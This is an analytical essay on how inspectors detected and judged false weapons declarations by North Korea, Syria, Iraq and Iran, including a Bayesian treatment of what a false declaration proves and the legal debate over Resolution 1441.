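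Inspectors had taken samples at the laboratory, and from July 1992 the IAEA found that the plutonium didn't match the waste or North Korea's account of how long the fuel had been in the reactor. This suggested that North Korea had both plutonium it hadn't declared and waste it hadn't shown anyone. Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to two odd gloves, each of which must have a partner somewhere. The agency's analyses also suggested that there had been several reprocessing campaigns.

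North Korea said that solution from its basic experiment in extracting plutonium had gone into the waste tank, and that it had told Blix so in May 1992. It repeated this explanation in a document that the United Nations (1995) circulated at a conference on the treaty. The explanation might account for the traces of other plutonium in the waste, but not for the mismatch between the declared plutonium and the declared history of the fuel it came from, since nobody claimed that the old solution had gone into that plutonium. The IAEA reported that North Korea had provided neither satisfactory explanations nor adequate documents.

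The IAEA next looked for the missing waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium. Blix told the Security Council that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. In September 1992 North Korea let agency officials briefly visit two sites at Yongbyon. One had nothing to do with nuclear work, and the agency dropped it. North Korea described the other as a one-storey building, and the officials saw some military equipment inside.

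Satellite pictures taken during construction showed that the building also had a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. The floor was laid out as if for nuclear waste. Other pictures showed a second site with the layout of a waste store. During the autumn somebody had covered it with earth, removed the road and planted trees and shrubs. Blix noted that the second site closely resembled a waste site near Baghdad that his inspectors knew.

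North Korea refused to let the agency take samples at either place. It said that they were military sites and objected to the agency's use of information from a third party, which Fischer identifies as the United States. The IAEA answered that its own samples had already cast doubt on the Initial Report, so it couldn't ignore the pictures. This put it in a better position than if it had started from the pictures, because an inspectorate that acts only on one government's intelligence can be accused of working for that government. North Korea did accuse IAEA officials of joining a plot, but the agency's samples had implied that there was hidden waste, and the pictures suggested where to look for it.

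The agency first asked for an informal visit, because it had never demanded a special inspection of an undeclared site and thought North Korea would find a visit easier to accept. After talks in Vienna and Pyongyang failed, Blix formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. Later that month the Board met in closed session, looked at the satellite pictures and heard a detailed account of the discrepancies. It called on North Korea to grant access and asked Blix to report back within a month. On 12 March North Korea announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

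On 1 April 1993 the Board made a finding of non-compliance, which is a treaty body's formal decision that a state has broken its obligations. It also found that the agency could not verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. But the finding of non-compliance was about access. Blix had reported breaches of the duty to co-operate and of the articles on inspections, but did not cite the article that had required the Initial Report. The Board therefore never formally ruled that the declaration was false. It didn't need to, because North Korea had refused in writing to admit the inspectors, and recognising that breach required no knowledge of isotopes.

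The technical case against the declaration was still strong. North Korea had said that there was one campaign, and the samples indicated several. Fischer concluded without qualification that the analyses had shown this, and that North Korea must have separated more plutonium than it declared. The agency couldn't say how much more. Blix told the Security Council that the analysis could not distinguish between "grams or kilograms". Chemists can tell from a drop of waste that another batch existed, but not how large it was. Even a few extra grams would make the declaration false, but other governments needed to know the total to judge whether North Korea had enough for a bomb.

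The IAEA had one more chance to find out whether North Korea had earlier removed fuel from the 5-megawatt reactor that it could have reprocessed, because the fuel now in the reactor carried a record of how long it had been there. In 1994 the IAEA proposed a way of unloading the rods that would preserve this record. North Korea rejected the proposal in May and unloaded the rods hastily and out of order, which made it virtually impossible to reconstruct the reactor's history.

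In May 1993 the Security Council had responded to the Board's finding by inviting North Korea to meet its obligations, with thirteen votes in favour and China and Pakistan abstaining. In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for two modern power reactors, fuel oil and better relations. Inspectors would not be allowed into the two suspected waste sites until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, which people expected to take at least five years. In Fischer's view, the United States had decided that it could accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, but not further production. At the end of 1995 the IAEA still couldn't verify that the Initial Report was complete.

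### Syria's chemical weapons

Inspectors contradicted a specific claim in North Korea's declaration within about three months of receiving it. Syria's declaration occupied inspectors for more than a decade, and they could neither confirm it nor replace it with a full account.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 were all destroyed, and that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. But the inspectors could not confirm that Syria had declared everything.

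Since 2014 the OPCW has listed 26 outstanding issues with Syria's declaration, of which it had resolved seven by May 2026. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria either hadn't declared or couldn't verify. President Bashar al-Assad's government repeatedly amended the declaration and held many rounds of consultations. The UAE Mission to the UN welcomed the twenty-fifth round in late 2023.

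When a government amends its declaration to add a missing item, it admits that the earlier version was incomplete. In that sense the Assad government had conceded a reporting breach several times. But each amendment also gave inspectors a new version to check, and a government can continue in this way for years if it admits only what inspectors can already prove. The talks also looked like co-operation, so states that wanted to avoid a confrontation could point to them.

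Between 2020 and 2023, OPCW inspectors collected samples at two sites that Syria had declared and found chemicals they hadn't expected there. They gave Syria the results in February 2021 and October 2023. In mid-2024, the OPCW (2024) was still asking for verifiable and "scientifically plausible" explanations. As with North Korea's waste, the samples contradicted the state's account but didn't show what the true one was.

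In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three chemical attacks in March 2017, declare all the chemical weapons it still held, and resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation, including its vote, but its declaration remained incomplete.

Assad fell in December 2024. The OPCW held that Syria's obligations remained the same under any government, so the new authorities inherited the duty to correct the declaration. They also had good reason to co-operate, since their enemy had done the concealing. OPCW teams began visiting in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and the OPCW had information about more than 100 others. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations, collected 19 samples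 and interviewed former weapons experts. They judged that at least four of those locations might be declarable.

In August 2025 inspectors took samples from decaying buried barrels. The samples contained a chemical warfare agent and a substance it breaks down into, and further samples in January 2026 indicated a second agent. The inspectors had to leave in March 2026 because of the security situation, but they returned in the spring. In May they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, at several undeclared locations on the northern coast and in central Syria.

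Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reports that Syria's envoy to the OPCW counted more than 70 rockets and bombs and also mentioned ingredients for sarin. These details came from Syria, but the OPCW independently confirmed that it had found undeclared munitions. UN News' *Syria* reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013, which suggests they may predate the original declaration. Russia's delegate to the Security Council complained that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly.

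In June 2026 Syria's new government amended the declaration, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). The bombs were empty, but the convention also treats munitions designed to deliver chemical agents as chemical weapons, so the inspectors did not need to find sarin in them to show that Syria should have declared them.

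These finds support the OPCW's central conclusion, which it had held for years, that the Assad government's declaration was neither accurate nor complete. Bombs at undeclared sites are much harder to attribute to poor records and wartime confusion than the discrepancies and odd samples the OPCW had relied on before May 2026. The new government, which had no reason to defend the old declaration, also accepted that Assad's officials had concealed the bombs.

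The finds don't yet show that the OPCW was right about the scale. Its unresolved issues concerned potentially large quantities of agents and munitions, but the inspectors have so far reported dozens of munitions and some barrels, and haven't published a total for the agent. Defence24 still counted 19 open issues after the bombs' destruction in August, so UN News was premature in describing the May discovery as closing a long-standing gap. The OPCW (2026) has begun a complete inventory of the programme's sites, equipment and munitions, which should eventually show how many of the old discrepancies correspond to real weapons. The Syrian state news agency SANA reported in *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة* that in early November 2026 a team also identified probable equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

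Other states rewarded Syria before it had given a full account. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only after completing everything the Executive Council had demanded, and as of May 2026 it had completed none of it. But in November 2025 the members had authorised the Council to restore the rights in view of whatever progress Syria made. The Council did so in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

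A willing government may still be unable to complete the declaration. Syria's foreign minister said in October 2026 that the work was hindered by landmines, damaged sites, and the hiding or destruction of records by Assad's officials. Evidence can also disappear after inspectors learn of it. In January 2026 Syria's army opened an investigation into how 75 undeclared cylinders had vanished from a site near Aleppo.

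## Iraq: false declarations with and without hidden weapons

In 1991 Iraq made false declarations while it had weapons programmes to hide. UN inspectors inferred from these early falsehoods that it had a secret biological weapons programme, and they were right. In 2002 Iraq submitted a deficient declaration, but by then it had no stockpiles left. The governments that drew a similar inference that year invaded the following March and found none.

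### The declarations of 1991

In Resolution 687, the Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire after the Gulf War and required Iraq to declare its weapons within fifteen days of 3 April 1991. The declaration had to cover chemical and biological weapons, missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and any nuclear material Iraq could use in weapons. Iraq declared some chemical weapons and missiles, denied having biological weapons, and left out its uranium enrichment work.

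The nuclear omission came to light in less than three months. In late June inspectors found lorries loaded with enrichment equipment, and Iraqi guards fired over their heads to keep them away. On 28 June the President of the Security Council deplored Iraq's refusal to give them access, according to a UN chronology. Early in July Iraq admitted that it had enriched uranium. The IAEA's Board of Governors met on 18 July to consider a report on Iraq's non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, according to *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions 687, 707 and 715* (IAEA, 1995). The Board then made the agency's first finding of non-compliance.

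In *Resolution 707* of 15 August 1991, the UN Security Council condemned Iraq's violations and demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure" of all its programmes for weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles. In late September, IAEA inspectors found a large quantity of documents on Iraq's efforts to acquire nuclear weapons. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, Iraqi officials took some of the papers back, and the inspectors refused to give up a second set. Because the inspectors had the programme's own files, they hardly needed to infer anything from the false declaration.

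On 2 August 1991 Iraq told the first biological weapons inspection team that it had done some military biological research, but only for defence. It kept to this story for almost four years. By early 1995 Iraq's official account was that ten people at a site called Salman Pak had worked on three kinds of bacteria from 1986 to 1990 and produced ten research papers.

### The missing growth media

UNSCOM had not found a biological weapon in Iraq. Its best evidence was that Iraq had not accounted for all of its growth media, the nutrient mixtures in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use these mixtures to identify infections, but a weapons plant can also use them to grow anthrax. UNSCOM gave the figures in an April 1995 report, published as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).

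In 1988 an Iraqi state import agency had bought nearly 39 tonnes of media. Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage, which left about 17 tonnes missing. Iraq said it had imported the media for hospitals and that the large amount was a one-off mistake. But its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so 39 tonnes would have lasted about 195 years, and the manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five years.

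The packaging was wrong for hospitals too. Media spoil quickly once opened, so hospitals normally receive packets of 100 grams to 1 kg, but Iraq's had come in drums of 25 to 100 kg. The import agency had also bought only a few types of media. These were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin, but did not include the types hospitals use most.

Iraq said it had sent the missing 17 tonnes of media to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War. According to Iraq, none had gone to places without riots, such as the Baghdad region. Nobody had tried to resupply the hospitals, although tonnes of the same media were in storage in good condition. Iraq produced documents to show that the Health Ministry had received the drums, then admitted it had "recreated" them.

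Evidence also contradicted Iraq's claim of a one-off mistake. UNSCOM learned that Iraq had bought more media in 1989 and 1990, and found evidence of further supplies in large packages. Throughout the period, the Health Ministry kept buying small quantities through its own import division. It ordered a few kilograms of two media only months after the other agency had imported 2¼ tonnes of them.

The same report described other purchases that would have been useful in a weapons programme. Iraq had bought four filling machines and a spray dryer, which it said were for making biological pesticides. The dryer could produce particles of 1 to 10 micrometres, a size that suits a weapon better than a pesticide. At Al Hakam, which Iraq described as a factory for animal feed, the designers had specified costly air filters for an animal house. When inspectors asked for the ventilation plan of another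 building there, Iraq said it had lost that page.

UNSCOM concluded from this evidence that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought the items, and used some of them, to produce agents for biological weapons. The wording was cautious. The inspectors could show that Iraq's claim to have bought the items for hospitals was false, but they could only infer the real purpose.

The inference was still strong. Measurement error can explain many balance gaps, but not one of 17 tonnes. Iraq had also given a detailed innocent explanation, which inspectors could test. They checked it against the amounts, packaging, types and paperwork, and it failed every check. An honest government might have bought too much media by mistake, but it would have had little reason to fabricate the delivery records.

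*Iraq's Biological Weapons Program* adds that at least two members of the Security Council had begun pressing in March 1995 to lift trade sanctions, but that the evidence about the growth media convinced them that Iraq was hiding a major programme.

### What Iraq admitted

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme and produced large quantities of two agents. It still denied putting them into weapons, and repeated the denial in a formal disclosure on 4 August. Three days later General Hussein Kamel Hassan, who had directed much of the weapons effort, left for Jordan. The government blamed him for hiding information and invited the inspectors back. On 17 August it told them to disregard the 4 August disclosure.

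Iraq now said it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents shortly before the Gulf War. UNSCOM's October report, the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), sets out the new claims. Iraq said it had produced at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin, 8,500 litres of concentrated anthrax and 2,200 litres of aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer. UNSCOM cautioned that it had not yet verified any of these figures.

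The general's defection explains only part of the confession, because Iraq had admitted the programme five weeks before he left. The growth media and Iraq's wish to end sanctions both help explain that first admission. Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz had said in May that his government would address the biological question if the prospects for lifting sanctions looked good. Iraq disclosed the bombs and warheads only after the defection.

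Even Iraq's confessions contained false declarations. UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq was still fitting its story to what inspectors could check, and had adjusted its July figures for agent production and media consumption to make the missing media appear accounted for.

They also said they had secretly destroyed the biological weapons in 1991. Resolution 687 required them to destroy their weapons under UN supervision, so this was itself a violation. Iraq said somebody had given the order orally in May or June 1991, but no Iraqi official could recall the exact date. Iraq showed inspectors where it said it had destroyed the missile warheads, then changed its story and couldn't identify the site with certainty.

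Inspectors had good reason to distrust Iraq's claims about destroying weapons. In 1992 Iraq said it had destroyed 89 long-range missiles on its own, but the true number was 83. Officials had added six to conceal that Iraq was making its own missile engines. After this discovery, UNSCOM said it would have to look again at everything Iraq claimed to have destroyed.

### The declaration of December 2002

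UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. In *Resolution 1441* (2002), the UN Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. In paragraph 3, it required a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" within 30 days. The declaration had to cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, their delivery systems, and all other chemical, biological and nuclear programmes, including civilian ones. In paragraph 4, the Council decided that false statements or omissions in the declaration, and failure to comply and co-operate, would be a further material breach.

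Iraq delivered a declaration of about 12,000 pages on 7 December 2002. Its central claim was that Iraq no longer had any weapons of mass destruction. On 19 December the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, said that the declaration contained "material omissions" that amounted to another material breach.

Blix, who now headed UNMOVIC, was also disappointed. He told the Security Council in January 2003 that most of the pages repeated earlier documents and did not seem to contain new evidence to settle the old questions. Nobody had verified, for example, what happened to 1.6 tonnes of the nerve agent VX and over 2 tonnes of growth media. Iraq might also have dropped about 6,500 fewer bombs in its 1980s war with Iran than it had claimed, in which case the rest might still exist.

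Blix had found one omission that looked deliberate. In a 1999 document, Iraq had acknowledged importing about 650 kg of growth media. It resubmitted the document in 2002 without the table that recorded this import and with the pages renumbered. This was much better evidence of concealment than a gap in the VX accounts. But Iraq had already admitted the import to inspectors, so concealing it would have been puzzling.

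In February Blix warned the Council not to conclude that items existed just because they were unaccounted for, though he did not rule out that they did. He and Powell agreed that the declaration was inadequate but differed over how much could be inferred from that.

After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group spent well over a year looking for the weapons. It reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles, only a small number of old chemical munitions from before 1991. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and it found no credible sign that production had resumed. It also concluded that Iraq appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992.

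The declaration was still false in some respects. The Survey Group found that Iraq's intelligence service had kept small undeclared laboratories for work on poisons, and that engineers had designed missiles with ranges well over the permitted limit. Iraq had also built the Al Samoud 2 missile, which flew up to 183 kilometres in tests, but it had declared this missile and was destroying its stock under UNMOVIC's supervision in March 2003. So Iraq had breached its reporting obligations and, in some of its missile work, the underlying restrictions, but its main claim, that its chemical and biological stockpiles were gone, was largely true.

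### Why a disarmed state could not account for itself

The most important reason was that Iraq secretly destroyed weapons in 1991. Inspectors who watch a state destroy 100 bombs can count them, but a state that destroys them in secret later has to prove from fragments and its officers' memories that there were 100 and not 90. The amount of liquid agent destroyed is even harder to prove, because agent poured into the ground leaves little evidence of its volume twelve years later.

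Iraq's earlier lies made the problem harder. Officials had inflated some figures to hide others, so they now had several inconsistent sets of accounts, and at most one could be right. They also said they had destroyed many of their documents. Their true explanations for missing records sounded the same as their earlier claims about the hospital media.

Some of the baseline figures were probably wrong. An army at war doesn't keep perfect records of the bombs it drops, and a factory under pressure to meet a target may report more agent than it makes. No search can resolve the resulting discrepancies, because the missing bombs were already dropped and the missing agent was never made.

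Junior officials could also be afraid to tell the government the truth. The Survey Group reported in 2005 that Iraqi scientists had dumped deactivated anthrax within sight of one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991 and were too frightened to admit it. Their government then gave inspectors a false account of what had happened to the anthrax, even though it was gone.

The Survey Group judged that Saddam wanted Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years, to believe that he might still have such weapons. A ruler in that position has reason to want a declaration that satisfies inspectors but leaves his neighbours in some doubt.

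The Council had also asked for a great deal in 30 days. At the vote on Resolution 1441, Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, said that Iraq would not be in violation if it took longer to report its civilian programmes (United Nations, *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations*, 2002). But Iraq's main difficulty was the missing records of 1991, which it could not have recovered with another month.

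### How much a false declaration proves

The probability that a false declaration hides weapons can be worked out with Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. Let *p* be the probability of hidden weapons before anyone sees the declaration, called the prior. Let *g* be the chance that a state with hidden weapons makes a false declaration, and *i* the chance that a state without them does. After a false declaration, the probability of hidden weapons is:

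*pg* / [*pg* + (1 − *p*)*i*]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 200 states are hiding weapons, so the prior is 50 per cent. Of those 100 states, 95 make false declarations. If 5 per cent of the 100 innocent states also make them, there are 100 false declarations in total, 95 of them from states hiding weapons. The probability that a state with a false declaration is hiding weapons is therefore 95 per cent.

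Now suppose that innocent states misdeclare 60 per cent of the time, because they have lost their records or destroyed their weapons in secret. There are then 155 false declarations, of which 95 still come from guilty states, so the probability that a state making a false declaration is guilty is 95/155, or about 61 per cent. The guilty states behave exactly as before, but a false declaration is now much weaker evidence of guilt.

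The answer also depends on the prior:

| Prior probability of hidden weapons | After a false declaration, if innocent states misdeclare 5% of the time | After a false declaration, if they misdeclare 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 15% |
| 50% | 95% | 61% |
| 90% | 99% | 93% |

Someone who was already 90 per cent sure that Iraq had hidden weapons would end up above 90 per cent in both columns, so the declaration of December 2002 could hardly have mattered to them. Many officials in Washington and London started out close to this position, with some reason, given what Iraq had concealed until 1995. But their certainty after the declaration came mostly from what they had already believed.

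The misdeclaration rate for innocent states is hard to estimate because it has to be the rate for states in the same situation as the accused. A rate of 5 per cent might be reasonable for a country with good archives and no past weapons programme, but even 60 per cent may be too low for one that had destroyed weapons without keeping records and then lied about it.

Counting each unresolved question separately also overstates the evidence for hidden weapons, because Iraq's gaps weren't independent. With the 60 per cent figure, one false statement multiplies the odds of hidden weapons by 95/60, or about 1.6. Ten independent false statements would multiply them by about 99, raising a prior of 50 per cent to 99 per cent. But if the same officials destroyed the VX, the bombs and the growth media in the same few months and kept no proper records, a single cause explains all the gaps, and ten gaps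 are only slightly better evidence than one.

Some falsehoods are also stronger evidence of guilt than others. Suppose that 30 per cent of guilty states would forge hospital delivery records, but only 2 per cent of innocent ones would. Most guilty states would not do it, but catching a state doing it would raise the probability of its guilt from 50 per cent to about 94 per cent. The forged papers of 1995 were this kind of evidence. A gap in the accounts of something that Iraq said it had destroyed was much weaker evidence, because a truthful Iraq would have had the gap too. The missing table of 2002 lies somewhere in between.

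An unsuccessful search should lower the probability of hidden weapons again. UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no stockpile. If such a search would miss an existing stockpile half the time, the probability would fall from 61 per cent to about 44 per cent. The search couldn't rule out well-hidden weapons, but it was a reason to be less confident in March than in December that Iraq had them.

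### The meaning of "and"

Governments also argued over what a false declaration would entitle them to do. On 7 December 2002, the day Iraq delivered its declaration, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel addressed this question in *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002). John Yoo, a senior lawyer in the department, wrote the memorandum for the Vice President's counsel.

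In paragraph 4 of Resolution 1441, the Council wrote that false statements or omissions "and" failure to comply and co-operate would constitute a further material breach. The word "and" left unclear whether Iraq would have to do both (the conjunctive reading) or whether either would be enough (the disjunctive reading).

Yoo chose the disjunctive reading. He argued that under the other reading, Iraq would not commit a further material breach if it made an honest declaration and then expelled or attacked the inspectors, or if it co-operated with every inspection but disclosed nothing. Neither result, he argued, made sense for a resolution meant to disarm Iraq. He also cited American court decisions in which judges had read "and" as "or", and a UN press release that said "any false statement or omission" would be a further material breach.

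The argument from absurd results is good, but the press release is weaker support than Yoo suggested. He attributed its wording to the Security Council, but the United Nations had marked the release as information for the media, not an official record. Paragraph 4 also does not have the word "any" before "false statements or omissions", which would make even the smallest omission a material breach.

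The dispute over "and" may also have mattered less than it seemed. Paragraph 3 required an accurate and complete declaration, so a state that made a false one had already failed to comply with the resolution. On this view, a single false declaration by Iraq would meet the test even if "and" required both a false statement and a failure to comply. One could reply that the Council must have meant some further failure, or it would not have mentioned both. Either reading leaves open how serious a false statement must be and who judges it. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly declined to say what counted as a false statement. On who judges, it relied on its earlier advice that the US President could determine a material breach, and that a breach of the Iraq resolutions allowed the United States to use force.

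### How serious an omission had to be

British officials started from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 60, a material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. If one party to a treaty among many states commits such a breach, the others can unanimously agree to suspend or end it. The official Iraq Inquiry, led by Sir John Chilcot, later published the government's discussions in *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*.

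Article 60 did not fit exactly, because Iraq's duty came from a Council resolution, not a treaty, and the article lets the other parties out of their obligations but does not authorise them to attack. But the Council had used the term "material breach" about Iraq since Resolution 707, and the Foreign Office expected most members to interpret it in the light of the convention. The Foreign Office looked at seven occasions on which the Council had found Iraq in material breach. Each time, members seemed to have believed that Iraq's conduct would seriously impede the inspectors.

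The Foreign Office therefore advised on 6 December 2002 that a minor violation would not be enough. A deficient declaration could not by itself be a reason for war, but it could become a material breach if inspectors later found significant discrepancies. Officials gave examples, such as weapons material that Iraq had left out of its declaration, or a receipt for uranium concentrate that it could not explain. The Foreign Secretary, Jack Straw, had told Parliament in November that a material breach had to be "something significant".

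According to the Iraq Inquiry, US National Security Council staff had also indicated at first that they would not treat trivial omissions as triggers for war. By mid-November the Foreign Office thought that Washington was lowering the threshold for war. President Bush was speaking of "zero tolerance", and the Defense Department wanted to test Saddam early.

The British standard suited the evidence better because it generally required evidence that would be unlikely to exist if Iraq were innocent, such as an undeclared cache of weapons rather than a missing ledger from 1991. But the Foreign Office did not apply this standard consistently. It also suggested that Iraq might be in breach if it failed to demonstrate convincingly that it had destroyed the items UNSCOM had listed in 1998, a test that a disarmed Iraq without records would also have failed.

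Another British paper, probably from the UK mission to the UN in New York, did not rely on paragraph 4. It argued that the Council had already found Iraq guilty in paragraph 1 and given it a suspended sentence in paragraph 2, so it was enough to show that Iraq had wasted its last chance, without proving a new breach. This makes the accuser's work much easier, but it gives up the main advantage of a declaration duty, which is that it provides a definite statement to disprove.

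### Who could decide on war

The British case for using force depended on what lawyers called the revival argument. In Resolution 678 of November 1990, the Council had authorised states to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait and restore peace in the region. Resolution 687 suspended that authority, but did not end it, in return for Iraq's promise to disarm. If Iraq broke the promise seriously enough, the ceasefire would lose its basis and the 1990 authority would revive.

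Carl-August Fleischhauer, the UN's chief lawyer, had accepted most of this in 1992. But he added that the Council had to agree that Iraq was in violation and that the violation was serious enough to destroy the basis of the ceasefire. Individual states could not decide this, because the original permission had come from the Council. Britain's senior law officers also advised in 1997 that the Council first had to find a sufficiently grave breach.

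Resolution 1441 did not settle whether the Council had to make another decision before states could use force against Iraq. Paragraph 4 sent any breach to the Council "for assessment", and paragraph 12 required members to meet and "consider the situation", but neither mentioned a further decision. The US, Britain and Mexico all voted for the resolution. At the vote, the US and British ambassadors said that it contained no "automaticity", meaning no automatic permission to use force. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, added that it did not stop any state from enforcing UN resolutions if the Council failed to act. Mexico's ambassador said that force was valid only with the Council's prior, explicit authorisation.

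Lord Goldsmith, the British Attorney General, told Straw in November 2002 that only the Council could determine whether there had been a serious breach. On 7 March 2003 he advised that a second resolution was the safest course, but that a "reasonable case" could be made for reviving the authority without one. He warned that a court might well disagree. Six days later he concluded that the "better view" was that war would be lawful without a further resolution.

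The United States and Britain sought a second resolution. Their draft, as CBS News reproduced it, noted that Iraq's declaration contained "false statements and omissions" and that Iraq had failed to comply and co-operate. By adopting it, the Council would have made the determination that Fleischhauer had required. The sponsors could not get enough support and gave up on 17 March without a vote. The invasion began three days later. The Iraq Inquiry took no position on whether the war was legal, a question its chairman said only a properly constituted court could resolve, according to Scottish Legal News' *Iraq Inquiry*.

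Without a Council decision, someone in London had to determine that Iraq had committed the breach. On 14 March Goldsmith's office wrote that the legal case required strong evidence of Iraqi non-compliance, and asked Prime Minister Tony Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed further material breaches. A reply the next day said this was Blair's "unequivocal view" and repeated, with one copying error, the wording of paragraph 4 about false statements and omissions. The Iraq Inquiry found it unclear what specific grounds Blair had relied on. A week before this exchange, Goldsmith had advised that the views of UNMOVIC and the IAEA would be highly significant as evidence, but the letters did not mention those views.

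## Iran and others: from undeclared sites to a finding of non-compliance

Tony Blair personally confirmed that Iraq was in breach. For nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's statute gives that decision to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. Goldschmidt, who had earlier run the agency's inspections as head of its safeguards department, divided the procedure into five steps in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009).

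1. Inspectors report the non-compliance to the director general, through the head of the safeguards department.
2. The director general passes the report to the Board.
3. The Board makes a formal finding of non-compliance.
4. The Board calls on the state to put things right at once.
5. The Board reports the state to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

The Board can take the last three steps together or one at a time. According to Goldschmidt, the Board doesn't have to make a finding if it thinks the circumstances don't warrant one. Once it has made a finding, it must report the state to the Security Council, but the statute sets no deadline. Governments that want to be lenient can therefore stop before step 3 or delay step 5, and they have done both.

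The director general does not need to use the word "non-compliance" in step 2. Iran later argued that the Board had no legal basis for reporting it in 2006, because the inspectors had never reached that conclusion. Goldschmidt replied that the 2004 report on Libya didn't contain the word either, although Libya had admitted to a secret weapons programme. In both cases the director general described breaches of the state's "obligation to comply", which means the same thing.

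### Iran's first finding

In November 2003 the director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that Iran had concealed many of its nuclear activities and so breached its safeguards agreement. According to Goldschmidt, Iran had tested centrifuges at a site called Kalaye Electric with 1.6 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin to enrich uranium, and had used about 400 kg each of two other uranium compounds, and 30 kg of uranium metal, in undeclared experiments. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid states to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, so the breach the inspectors had established was Iran's failure to report its activities.

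The Board could have made a finding that month. But in October the foreign ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom had made a deal with Iran in Tehran. Iran promised to answer the agency's questions, suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement under which a state declares more of its nuclear-related work and opens more places to inspectors. Diplomats understood the ministers' reply to mean that the three countries would not seek to refer Iran to the Security Council in November if it kept these promises.

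Iran signed the protocol in December, but in the summer of 2004 it told the agency it intended to resume enrichment-related work. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities. When Iran failed to do so, the Council passed a series of sanctions resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

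The Board took more than two years to move from ElBaradei's report to the referral, and the breaches he had described did not change in that time. Meanwhile, the three European governments could offer to hold off on a referral in exchange for Iran's promises.

### When a new plant must be declared

A state and the IAEA also agree on rules about when each declaration is due. Under the original version of one such rule, Code 3.1, a state had to send the agency the design of a new facility at least 180 days before nuclear material first entered it. By then the plant could be almost finished. Under Modified Code 3.1, which the agency introduced after its discoveries in Iraq, a state must report a new facility as soon as it decides to build one.

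Iran accepted the modified rule in 2003. In March 2007, with UN sanctions in force, it announced that it would return to the old rule, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the change. The Board holds that Iran took on the obligation in 2003 and that Article 39 of its safeguards agreement prevents it from suspending the rule on its own. If Iran were right, a state could drop the earlier deadline shortly before starting a plant it wanted to hide.

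Whether there is a breach can depend on which rule applies. In September 2009 Iran told the agency about an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, where construction was well advanced. Because the plant did not yet contain nuclear material, Iran could claim that its declaration was on time under the old rule, although it was years late under the modified one.

A similar question arises about a plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog increasingly concerned about Iran enrichment plant, report says*. If Iran had applied the modified rule, the agency would have received preliminary design information when Iran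 decided to build the plant.

### Four undeclared locations

The Board's second finding against Iran grew out of questions that inspectors first asked Iran in 2019 about four undeclared sites. Inspectors visited three of them: Turquzabad in 2019, and Varamin and Marivan in 2020. At each one they found uranium particles "of anthropogenic origin", according to the IAEA (2025), which means that people had processed the uranium.

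The agency concluded that Iran used Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018 to store unknown nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both, left over from an older programme. The items were then removed, and the agency doesn't know where they went.

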